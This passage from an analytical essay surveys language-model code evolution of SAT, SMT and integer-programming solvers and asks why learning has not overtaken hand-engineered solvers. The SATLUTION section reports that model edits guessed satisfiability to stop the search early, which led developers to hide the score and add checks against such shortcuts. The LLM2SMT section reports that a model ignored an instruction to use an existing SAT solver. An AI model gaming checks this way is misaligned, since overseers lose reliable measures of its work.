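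Tuned Kissat won easily on Zamkeller, and nearly all of its advantage over ordinary Kissat came from one setting. Switching off simplification cut Kissat's score from 2,230 to 496, where lower is better. This change helped more than all of AutoModSAT's new code, and AutoModSAT could not make it because simplification lies outside the seven functions it can rewrite.

The tuning program was also limited to 50 trials per solver, which is few for a solver with as many settings as Kissat, so a longer search might have narrowed some of AutoModSAT's leads. AutoModSAT's search scored its edits on all the formulas in each family, and the table covers those same formulas. In separate tests, the edited solvers worked well on new formulas from their own family but had difficulty with other families.

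### The winner of the 2025 SAT Competition

The main track of the SAT Competition mixes many problem families, so a specialized solver has little chance there. AE-Kissat-MAB won in 2025. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* how they used three language models to improve Kissat. DeepSeek-R1 analysed strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 proposed new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. This short description circulates as a repost on a Chinese programming blog, but it is credible because its seven authors match the winning team listed in the official results.

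The team entered three solvers, each changed mainly in one function. AE-Kissat-bump has a new rule for how quickly activity scores grow. AE-Kissat-rescale switches pseudo-randomly between three ways of shrinking scores that become too large. AE-Kissat-MAB has a new version of `restart_mab()`, the function in which the bandit from Kissat-MAB picks a scoring rule at a restart. The bandit is a simple learning rule that people had earlier built into a hand-engineered solver. The language model's version adjusts how much the bandit explores and tracks the gains from its choices.

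The table compares the winner with the runner-up, Kissat-public, which Kissat's developers entered. The figures come from Codel and colleagues, with the unsatisfiable counts obtained by subtraction.

| | AE-Kissat-MAB | Kissat-public |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable formulas solved | 173 | 163 |
| Unsatisfiable formulas solved | 154 | 158 |
| All formulas solved | 327 | 321 |
| PAR-2, satisfiable formulas (seconds) | 716 | 1,397 |

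The winner's lead came entirely from satisfiable formulas. On unsatisfiable formulas, the winner finished outside the top three, although another solver from the same team, AE-Kissat-bump, came third with 159 solved.

Luck matters more on satisfiable formulas, where the search ends as soon as the solver finds any solution. To prove that a formula has no solution, the solver has to rule out every possibility. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* reports a rerun of both solvers on the research team's own computers, where AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 formulas and Kissat-public 331, half the earlier lead. Still, a PAR-2 score about half as high on satisfiable formulas is too big a difference to attribute to luck alone.

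It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the language models' edit, because none of the 2025 entries appears to combine the same version of Kissat with the original bandit. The team's other two entries, made with the same method, missed the overall top three.

### SATLUTION and whole repositories

Most of the edits so far fit inside one function, but SATLUTION, the system in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, works on entire solver repositories with hundreds of files. Its developers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland started it with five solvers from the 2024 competition, including that year's winning version of Kissat and one solver with symmetry breaking. They did not let it run several solvers side by side. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned the changes and another wrote the code.

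A new version first had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer. It then ran on a larger set of past competition formulas. A program checked each solution against its formula, and an external checker examined each proof. Only versions that passed both stages could earn a reward for speed. The speed test used all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, spread over 800 computers so that it took under an hour and a half.

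The process discarded at least 24 versions. Eleven crashed on some formulas, four failed the checks on their answers or proofs, and nine were much slower than before. The models did worse in an early trial without written rules, where seven versions failed and eight were much slower over 20 cycles. Some proposed edits stopped the search early on a guess that the formula had a solution. The developers therefore wrote rules that forbade such shortcuts, and the system added its own rules after each failure, such as a ban on a code pattern that had caused a crash.

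For the first 33 cycles, the developers hid the PAR-2 score from the models, in case the models found tricks that improved the score without improving the solver. The early feedback emphasized the number of formulas solved, and the models mostly improved the solver's performance on unsatisfiable formulas. Once the feedback included PAR-2, they concentrated on solving satisfiable formulas faster. AE-Kissat-MAB had won with the same balance of strengths.

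On the 2025 competition formulas, the three best SATLUTION solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, compared with 334 for the competition winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, on the same hardware. The best solver's lead of 13 formulas is about twice the margin by which AE-Kissat-MAB won the official competition. The language models had received no feedback from these formulas. If the developers picked the three solvers by their 2025 scores, the lead is slightly inflated, but even the third solved ten more formulas than AE-Kissat-MAB.

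In the abstract, the developers say that SATLUTION beat the "human-designed winners" of 2025. Elsewhere in the paper they call AE-Kissat-MAB an evolved solver, which agrees with Ding and colleagues' account. SATLUTION's closest rival, AE-Kissat-MAB, was therefore also a solver that language models had edited. SATLUTION led Kissat-public, the best-placed entry from Kissat's own developers, by 16 formulas.

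SATLUTION also needed more human help than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. It often got stuck when run without help, and people had to intervene when it produced wrong answers or memory errors. The developers found the models good at concrete programming tasks but short of ideas about SAT solving, so in the later stages they chose the general strategies themselves and left the implementation to the models. They had also written the evaluator and most of the checks by hand.

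The project used about $1,900 worth of model output and 90,000 processor hours, which would cost $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices. That is cheap for a state-of-the-art solver, but these figures exclude the developers' time and everything that went into the five seeds.

The models changed or added nearly 13,000 lines of C and C++, but most of the ideas were familiar. They included bandit algorithms that control how much effort the solver spends on strengthening clauses, a more compact way to store clauses in memory, and symmetry breaking, which one of the seeds already had. The changes are so entangled that the developers did not measure them separately. SATLUTION may have gained a good deal just by combining the strengths of its seeds, and nobody has compared it with a solver that human experts built from the same seeds.

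### Evolved rules for integer programming

*LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied code evolution to the rule SCIP uses to choose a branching variable. A language model writes a short formula that scores each candidate variable from at most ten features. A tuning program then sets the formula's constants by running SCIP on four small problems, and the system scores the result on eight. Magellan divided the work the same way when it evolved LLVM's inlining rule. LLM4Branch optimizes for a small search tree, so it needs no examples from strong branching.

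The table shows average solving times in seconds on the largest problems in the four standard families. The last two methods run on graphics processors. SORREL is a graph network that uses reinforcement learning.

| Family | Reliability branching | LLM4Branch | Graph network | SORREL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 983 | 953 | 847 | 1,173 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 222 | 245 | 199 | 204 |
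| Facility location | 675 | 512 | 609 | 726 |
| Independent set | 2,344 | 1,512 | 2,757 | 2,134 |

Hou and colleagues also count how often each method was the fastest, excluding the two that use graphics processors. The exclusion is reasonable for users without such hardware, but it makes LLM4Branch look better on set covering, where the graph network was faster on average. On auctions, both excluded methods and the hand-engineered reliability rule were faster than LLM4Branch. On facility location and independent set, LLM4Branch was the fastest of all the methods.

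The evolved rules often disagree with strong branching. On small independent set problems, the rule picked strong branching's first choice 25 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the graph network. When the researchers rewarded the language model for agreement with strong branching instead of for small trees, agreement rose to 39 percent, but the average solving time rose from 11 to 45 seconds. This supports Cheng and Basu's advice to train on the size of the whole tree. It also suggests that code evolution works better with that goal than TGPPO's reinforcement learning did, although TGPPO had the harder task of finding one rule for many kinds of problem.

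*MILP-Evo* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evolved a branching rule and a cut-selection rule together as one program. A version of Gemini 3 Flash made 400 rounds of changes for each problem family. Programs were selected by SCIP's running time on small problems, and any that failed to solve one of those problems was discarded. The table shows the results in seconds for three families on the largest problems, with unsolved runs counted as 3,600.

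| Family | SCIP's default | MILP-Evo | Graph network, graphics processor | COPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 2,956 | 2,896 | 2,493 | 2,719 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 308 | 382 | 191 | 161 |
| Independent set | 3,156 | 806 | 3,600 | 1,531 |

Nie and colleagues excluded the commercial solver COPT and the graph network run on a graphics processor from their win counts. On auctions, COPT took less than half as long as MILP-Evo. Even SCIP's default rules beat MILP-Evo on auctions and on the largest facility location problems, where SCIP took 675 seconds and MILP-Evo took 762.

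On independent set, however, MILP-Evo solved all 50 problems while COPT solved 43, and its average time was about half of COPT's. Very few learned methods have beaten a commercial solver on any family of problems, although COPT is a general-purpose program and MILP-Evo's rules were specialized for this family. Evolving the cut and branching rules together seems to have been essential. When Nie and colleagues combined the best rule of each kind from separate searches, the average time was 2,299 seconds instead of 806.

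Neither team tested the sparse branching model of Bayramoğlu and colleagues, the closest alternative to an evolved formula, so it is unclear whether a language model finds better branching rules than a simple statistical method.

In *Agentic MIP Research*, Xu, Zhou and Pokutta (2026) had language-model agents write SCIP plugins that detect a pattern spread over many linear constraints and make deductions from it. For example, if three jobs must start at different hours and two of them can only start at hour one or two, the third cannot start at either. A solver that processes each constraint separately may not deduce this.

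The agents tested each plugin on small artificial problems for which a program could list every valid solution, so a plugin that removed a valid solution would fail the test. They also compared each idea with SCIP's existing code and rejected duplicates. With the new plugins, SCIP solved five more problems from the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, while the upgrade from SCIP 9 to SCIP 10 had added two. But the agents could use the same benchmark while developing the plugins, so this gain is weaker evidence than an equal gain on new problems would be.

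### A solver with no human-written code

All of these systems started from a solver that people had built. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) tested whether a language model could build one by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). SMT extends SAT by letting a variable represent a statement such as $x = y$. Their solver handles statements about equality and unknown functions. For example, $x = y$ and $f(x) \neq f(y)$ cannot both hold, whatever $f$ is, but a plain SAT solver would treat them as two unrelated variables and could set both to true.

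Janota and Olšák wrote no code and barely inspected what the model wrote. They gave the model instructions, the official specification of the input language and a published paper containing the main algorithm. The first version of the solver ignored "and" and "or". The model also wrote its own crude SAT solver, although Janota and Olšák had instructed it to use an existing one. To find subtler errors, they had the model write a program that generated random formulas and compared the new solver's answers with those of an established solver.

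The model had at least one good idea of its own. Some standard test formulas contain a chain of choices like

$$(x_1 = y_1 \wedge y_1 = x_2) \vee (x_1 = z_1 \wedge z_1 = x_2),$$

followed by a similar choice for $x_2$ and $x_3$, and so on, together with the claim that the first and last $x$ differ. Both options in each choice imply that the two $x$'s are equal, so the formula is impossible. A solver that tries the options one at a time may need $2^n$ combinations for a chain of $n$ links. Janota and Olšák described the difficulty and asked for a way round it. The model wrote a step that finds the equalities common to both options and adds them before the search, after which the solver handled these formulas instantly.

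With a limit of 180 seconds, the finished solver solved 7,468 standard test problems, while the established solvers Z3 and cvc5 solved 7,500 and 7,494. The new solver was also slower, coming within a second of the best time on 6,486 problems, compared with 7,491 for Z3. Language models can also improve established solvers. *SolSearch*, an early project presented in 2025, reports that its edits improved Z3's PAR-2 score by 11 percent.

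Writing proofs was the hardest part of the task. When a formula had no solution, the solver was meant to output a proof that Lean could check, but Lean confirmed only 285 of 4,169. Most of the others exceeded one of Lean's limits, and none turned out to be wrong. Janota and Olšák had to write a sample proof themselves before the model could meet Lean's requirements.

The "zero human-written code" in the paper's title also excludes a large component, CaDiCaL, which people developed over many years and which solves the underlying SAT problem. The model wrote the layer around it, for one well-documented theory, and established solvers were available to check its answers. Anthropic's agents similarly relied on GCC to find bugs in their C compiler. These results show that a model can build a competitive solver from published ideas and existing parts. They don't contradict Sun and colleagues' finding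 that models could not write a competitive general-purpose SAT solver from scratch, though that finding may not hold for the strongest current models. Green and colleagues' agents already write SAT solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas.

### Who gets the credit

One can regard all of this as a success for engineering. People designed AE-Kissat-MAB's conflict-driven clause learning, its activity scores, and its methods for deleting weak clauses and simplifying the formula. The rewritten `restart_mab()` depends on the rest of the solver, which would still be strong with the original function. People also invented the proof formats that let SATLUTION reject faulty versions, and without reliable checks its models drifted into guessing answers.

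Denying the language models credit because they started from a human-written solver would also deny credit to almost every human winner. Kissat-MAB, which won in 2021, was an edit of Kissat, and its three developers got the credit because their change produced the win. By that standard, the language models and the team that organized them deserve credit for the 2025 result.

SATLUTION's developers say they had limited knowledge of how SAT solvers work inside, yet they finished with a better solver than the specialists had entered. Some of the expertise came from the seeds and some from the models' training text, which presumably includes decades of published work on SAT. Language models did most of the work of turning that expertise into working code, choosing between alternatives and testing the results, which SAT researchers used to do themselves. The method is also more general than a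 bandit for SAT solvers, since similar loops have produced planning heuristics and inlining rules.

The two positions are compatible if the search method is considered separately from the rules inside it. No learned program has replaced conflict-driven clause learning or branch and bound as the search method, but language models have taken over part of the engineer's job of improving those rules, at least in these experiments. The evidence is strongest for SAT, where SATLUTION beat the best entries on a varied set of formulas not used in its development. In integer programming, the gains are mostly limited to particular families of problems and to SCIP, and commercial solvers are still ahead on some of those families.

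A symmetry-breaking solver won the 2026 SAT Competition, but AI-written solvers competed separately, so the result does not show whether they are better than solvers written by experts. The label "AI-generated" will also become harder to apply as more programmers use language models for routine work. A direct contest between two teams would be more informative. Both would start with the same five solvers and computing budget, and have a few weeks to improve the solvers. One team would be experts working without language models, and the other would run a code evolution loop without expert help. The judges would then test both teams' solvers on formulas collected afterwards.

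## What separates these domains from those overtaken suddenly

The best-known explanation of why general methods win is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that methods able to use ever more computation beat methods built on human knowledge because computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into programs, which helped for some years, but then progress leveled off and simpler methods using far more computation did better.

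Sutton names two general methods that scale with computation, search and learning. SAT and MIP solvers use search, so they are not clear exceptions to his argument, even though they contain decades of human work.

### Search as a general method

The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 used massive search and very little learning. It disappointed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. Conflict-driven clause learning and branch and bound are also forms of search. They don't imitate how people solve problems, and they work on any formula or integer program, whatever it describes.

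To fit Sutton's argument, a solver also has to benefit from faster computers. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new SAT solvers on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. The table shows how many of 200 formulas each solver solved within 900 seconds per formula.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
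| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Twenty years of better hardware let GRASP solve three more formulas and MapleSAT 118 more. The formulas came from contests in 2009 and 2012, so developers may have tuned the newer solvers on similar formulas. Still, modern solvers clearly benefit much more from extra computation than GRASP did.

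People gave them that ability, however, and Sutton expected built-in knowledge to plateau. In SAT solving, it hasn't plateaued in about thirty years. One could reply that he gave no deadline, or that he objected mainly to programs modelled on how people believe they think, which hardly describes a rule for deleting clauses. Both replies defend his argument, but they also make it harder to test.

Compilers are a clearer exception. LLVM's default inlining rule still compares an estimate with a threshold and does no search. In chip placement, by contrast, the top-ranked program in the 2026 contest used search.

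SAT and MIP solvers therefore fit Sutton's claim about search, but so far they are exceptions to his claim about human knowledge. Learning replaced the hand-written rules inside the search in Go but has mostly failed to do so in solvers, and this difference needs explaining.

### Four domains that changed quickly

**Image classification.** Before 2012, the best programs for naming the object in a photograph worked in two stages. Hand-designed formulas such as SIFT summarized the directions of edges around selected points, and a fairly simple trained classifier chose a label from the summaries. The neural network AlexNet learned both stages from 1.2 million labelled photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, its top five guesses did not include the right label for 15 percent of the photographs, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Sutton writes that modern networks keep only convolution,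 which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few similar assumptions.

**Go.** Before 2016, the strongest Go programs used tree search. To judge a position, they played it to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counted the wins. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself and judged positions without playing them out to the end.

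A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To predict that shape, programs such as Rosetta assembled candidates from fragments of known structures and searched for the one with the lowest energy, calculated with a formula that people had designed and adjusted. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 trained on roughly 170,000 known structures and predicts atom positions from the protein's sequence and related sequences. At CASP, a blind contest in structure prediction, its median backbone error in 2020 was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

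Conventional models for medium-range weather forecasting divide the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly use physical equations to calculate how it changes over a few minutes. Learned models train on decades of past weather and predict the state several hours ahead in one step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms leading physics-based models by up to 20 percent on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

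Weather is the least complete of the four cases, because learned models have overtaken physics models on many accuracy scores but have not replaced them. ECMWF runs AIFS alongside its physics model and says that its physics-based ensemble, which has a finer grid, "remains indispensable" for detailed forecasts. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that physics-based models were also better on weather outside the historical range. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan explain that most learned models are trained on, and start their forecasts from, estimates of the atmosphere that ECMWF's physics model helped to produce. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that works directly from observations instead.

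### Exact rules, proof and time

People found a good rule for choosing which variable to guess next in a SAT formula, but they never found a rule that judged Go moves well enough. A SAT formula defines exactly what counts as a solution, and the rules of Go define a win, but neither specifies which step to take next. Image classification lacks even an exact definition of success, because nobody can write down what makes a photograph a picture of a cat, and this fits the success of learning there.

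The need for proof separates the groups better, though imperfectly. Weather forecasters don't have to prove that tomorrow's forecast is right, while a MIP solver has to prove that no better solution exists. But chip designers don't need proof that their layout is optimal either, and AlphaChip still trails commercial software on public designs. The need for proof also doesn't explain why learned guidance has had so little effect inside exact solvers, where a bad guess slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong.

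Learning methods can also produce proofs. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm with no human input, and that the result has a formal version in the proof language Lean. Users' need for a proof rules out a network that outputs only an answer, but not a language model that writes an algorithm and proves it correct.

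The time per decision matters a great deal in SAT, where a solver may make thousands of decisions a second. It doesn't explain chip placement, since AlphaChip can take days over one layout and annealing still usually produces shorter wires. In chess, lack of time led programmers to use a smaller network rather than none. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how Stockfish, the top chess program since 2020, kept its engineered search but began judging positions with a learned network hundreds of times smaller than that of its rival Leela. The sparse branching model for SCIP succeeded in much the same way.

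The amount of computation needed by the method a network competes with seems to matter more than the time limit. The physical simulation that runs alongside AIFS uses about 1,000 times as much energy per forecast, and AlphaGo Zero's network replaced a large number of simulated games. In a SAT solver, however, a network competes with activity scores that take only a few additions to update.

### Variety and training data

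Every Go game starts on the same board, all weather happens in one atmosphere, and proteins share the same building blocks and a long evolutionary history. SAT formulas have less in common, since they may describe circuits, timetables or ciphers. *Machine Learning for Mathematical Software* (2018) notes that there is rarely a single dominant SAT solver, because different solvers do best on different instances. Learned weather models also have trouble with record-breaking events, which suggests that learning methods in general are weak on unfamiliar cases.

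However, unfamiliar instances can't explain why learned solvers lost to the engineered program KaMIS on graphs like those they had trained on. The explanation also doesn't fit language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than the engineered planner LAMA across eight quite different domains, without separate training for any of them.

The availability of training data is a more promising explanation. A Go program can generate as many games as computing time allows, but the label for a hard SAT formula usually comes from solving the formula. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) showed in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that a faster generator can't fully solve this problem.

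Suppose a fast program used random choices to generate correctly labeled formulas, and could generate every formula that has no solution. The random choices that produced such a formula would be a short proof that it has no solution, because anyone could rerun the program with the same choices and get the same formula and label. Most researchers believe that some formulas with no solution have no short proof of any kind that they are unsolvable, a conjecture known as NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, every fast generator of correctly labeled formulas misses some of the unsolvable ones, and a network trained on its output learns an easier problem.

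Yehuda and colleagues demonstrated the danger on a database problem, which asks whether the results of one query always include those of another. They labelled a small set of examples with a theorem prover, then made 99 variants of each using changes that kept the label correct. A network trained on these examples was right 94 percent of the time on new ones made the same way. Its accuracy fell on the complete set of 537 million pairs of very small queries, where always answering "no" would have been right more than 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell further on a balanced set of larger queries.

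The theorem is about yes-or-no labels, though, which learned branching doesn't need. Researchers can record as many strong branching decisions as they have time for. AlphaFold 2 succeeded even though most of its training structures came from slow laboratory work.

A learning method can overtake hand-engineered systems even when its reward arrives late. AlphaGo Zero learned from one win or loss after a couple of hundred moves, which is about as little feedback as AlphaChip gets for a whole layout. But AlphaGo Zero's reward measured exactly what a Go player wants, which is to win, whereas AlphaChip's proxy cost is a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality.

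### Growing errors, strong rivals and small budgets

In integer programming, a few bad branching choices can make a search tree grow exponentially in the worst case. But growing errors alone are not enough to make learning fail, since it succeeded at weather forecasting, and the atmosphere is the standard example of a system in which small errors grow. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that learned models step forward from their own predictions, so an error at one step affects all the later ones. The first models tended to produce overly smooth maps without small-scale features, but they could still match or exceed physics-based models.

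Errors grow in the physics models too, so error growth did not put learning at a special disadvantage. Similarly, SCIP's default branching rule departs from strong branching, as learned rules do. Whether a learned rule makes worse mistakes than an engineered one varies between problem families.

In SAT solving, the baseline improves with every contest. The contest also gets harder, because teams can submit harder formulas as their solvers improve. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each main-track team's new formulas should include at least ten that take the old solver MiniSat more than a minute but that the team's own solver can solve within an hour.

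Regular contests didn't prevent older methods from being overtaken suddenly in other domains. ImageNet held one every year and CASP has run every two years since 1994, while ECMWF had refined its physics model for decades. Contests may have helped learning methods by supplying data and a score that everyone accepted. Room for improvement probably matters more. The ImageNet runner-up failed on a quarter of the photographs, and the best Go programs played at the level of strong amateurs. In the commercial solver Xpress, by contrast, a perfect prediction of when to use local cuts would have saved only 11 percent of the running time.

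The last possible explanation is a difference in budgets. The graph network for branching has 64,000 weights, compared with billions in a language model, so a much larger effort might succeed. However, AlexNet needed less than a week of training on two consumer graphics cards, while Google put far more computation into AlphaChip and it remains unsettled whether it beats older methods. The best support for the budget explanation comes from planning, where language models went from solving none of the test tasks to rivalling the best planners, thanks to investments made mainly for other purposes.

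### Nine domains and eight explanations

The table puts the explanations together. "Yes" means that a domain has a property that should make it harder for learning to take over. The first four rows are the domains where learning advanced quickly. Many of the entries are judgement calls. For example, compilers get a "partly" for varied instances because programs vary enormously but programmers share many habits.

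| Domain | Exact rules | Proof needed | Little time per decision | Varied instances | Scarce training signal | Errors grow | Long-refined rival | Small learning budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | no | no | no | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| Go | yes | no | partly | no | no | partly | yes | no |
| Protein structure | partly | no | no | no | partly | no | yes | no |
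| Weather | partly | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | partly |
| SAT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Integer programming | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Classical planning | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| Compilers | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | no | yes | partly |
| Chip placement | partly | no | no | partly | yes | partly | yes | no |

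Whether instances vary comes closest to separating the two groups, and the need for proof would separate them nearly as well if not for chip placement. With nine domains and eight properties, though, one property could easily fit this well by chance. The results on KaMIS also show that variety doesn't fully explain the difference.

SAT has almost every property on the list, so learning was unlikely to take over there first. Chip placement is harder to explain, because it needs no proof of optimality, allows hours of computation per chip and has attracted serious investment. Its clearest handicap is the unreliable reward.

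The table leaves out how good the existing rule was and how little computation it needed, which may matter as much as anything in the table. Learning did well in tensor compilers, where timing every version of a program would take too long, and in Xpress's choice of scaling method, where no good rule existed. But cut selection has no good expert rule either, and the neural system HEM was still much slower there than SCIP's simple formula. This explanation is also easier to apply in hindsight, because the best evidence that a rule was poor is often that a network later beat it.

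### Structural limits or a late start

If Yehuda and colleagues are right, networks trained on generated examples will keep failing on the parts of a hard problem that those examples don't cover, however large the networks become. Their argument applies to methods that need a dense sample of the whole problem, so it doesn't rule out a network that specializes in one company's schedules or one that guides an exact solver.

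SAT's NP-hardness does not by itself explain why learning has not overtaken hand-engineered solvers. Go on boards of unlimited size and simplified versions of protein folding are also very hard in the worst case, yet learning succeeded on the positions and proteins that people cared about. Similarly, CDCL solves many industrial formulas, even though worst-case theory gives no reason to expect this.

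A result from October 2026 shows how far worst-case theory can be from practice. The exponential-time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three literals per clause) needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm that, for $m$ clauses, takes

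$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

It doesn't help practical SAT solving either, even though it disproves a famous assumption about how hard SAT is. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to do anything else.

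Others think learning just needs more time. In 2020, Nair and colleagues wrote that better models and algorithms could bring "even bigger improvements" to MIP solvers. They acknowledged that a network which imitates an expert can't be expected to surpass it, and looked to reinforcement learning to remove that limit. They also listed obstacles, including the difficulty of working out which of many early decisions led to a good result. *The Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization Competition (ML4CO)* (2022), a report on a contest to replace parts of a solver with learned models, concluded that the approach had potential but needed more work before it was useful in practice.

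*Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) argues that networks can now learn the heuristics that people used to engineer. Its network produces solutions without an explicit search, although it relies on the Hungarian algorithm, a hand-designed method from the 1950s, to turn its output into a valid solution. The paper goes further than Sutton, who expected search to remain one of the two methods that matter.

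If learning methods are only late, larger models and budgets should steadily close the gap with hand-engineered systems, including on mixed sets of problems. There is little sign of this for networks inside solvers. Six years after Nair and colleagues' forecast, a much smaller model beat the graph network at branching, and the reinforcement learning system TGPPO still did worse on average than SCIP's default rule. Nobody has tried a very large network on the problem with a budget like those for language models, so the forecast could still come true.

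The record of language models looks much more like a late start. Their progress in planning took only a few years, though they still use far more computation than planners do. They have also become good at improving solvers. According to *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, an AI-tuned solver could win in the separate AI track of the 2026 SAT Competition only by outperforming the best solver made without AI. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the category for satisfiable formulas in the parallel contest. The article is favourable to the team and doesn't give the margin of victory, and the team's system drew on expert knowledge.

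Yehuda and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this result, because a solver rewritten by a language model doesn't have to learn the answers to hard formulas from labelled examples. Sutton came closer to anticipating the result in his essay, where he wanted researchers to stop building in their own discoveries and leave the search for good approximations to "our methods, not … us".

The two views still lead to different predictions about networks that run inside a solver. If the delay view is right, a solver with such a network should eventually win the main track of the SAT Competition on the same processors as its rivals. If the structural view is right, the winning solvers will keep using activity scores and bandits, whether people or machines write the code.
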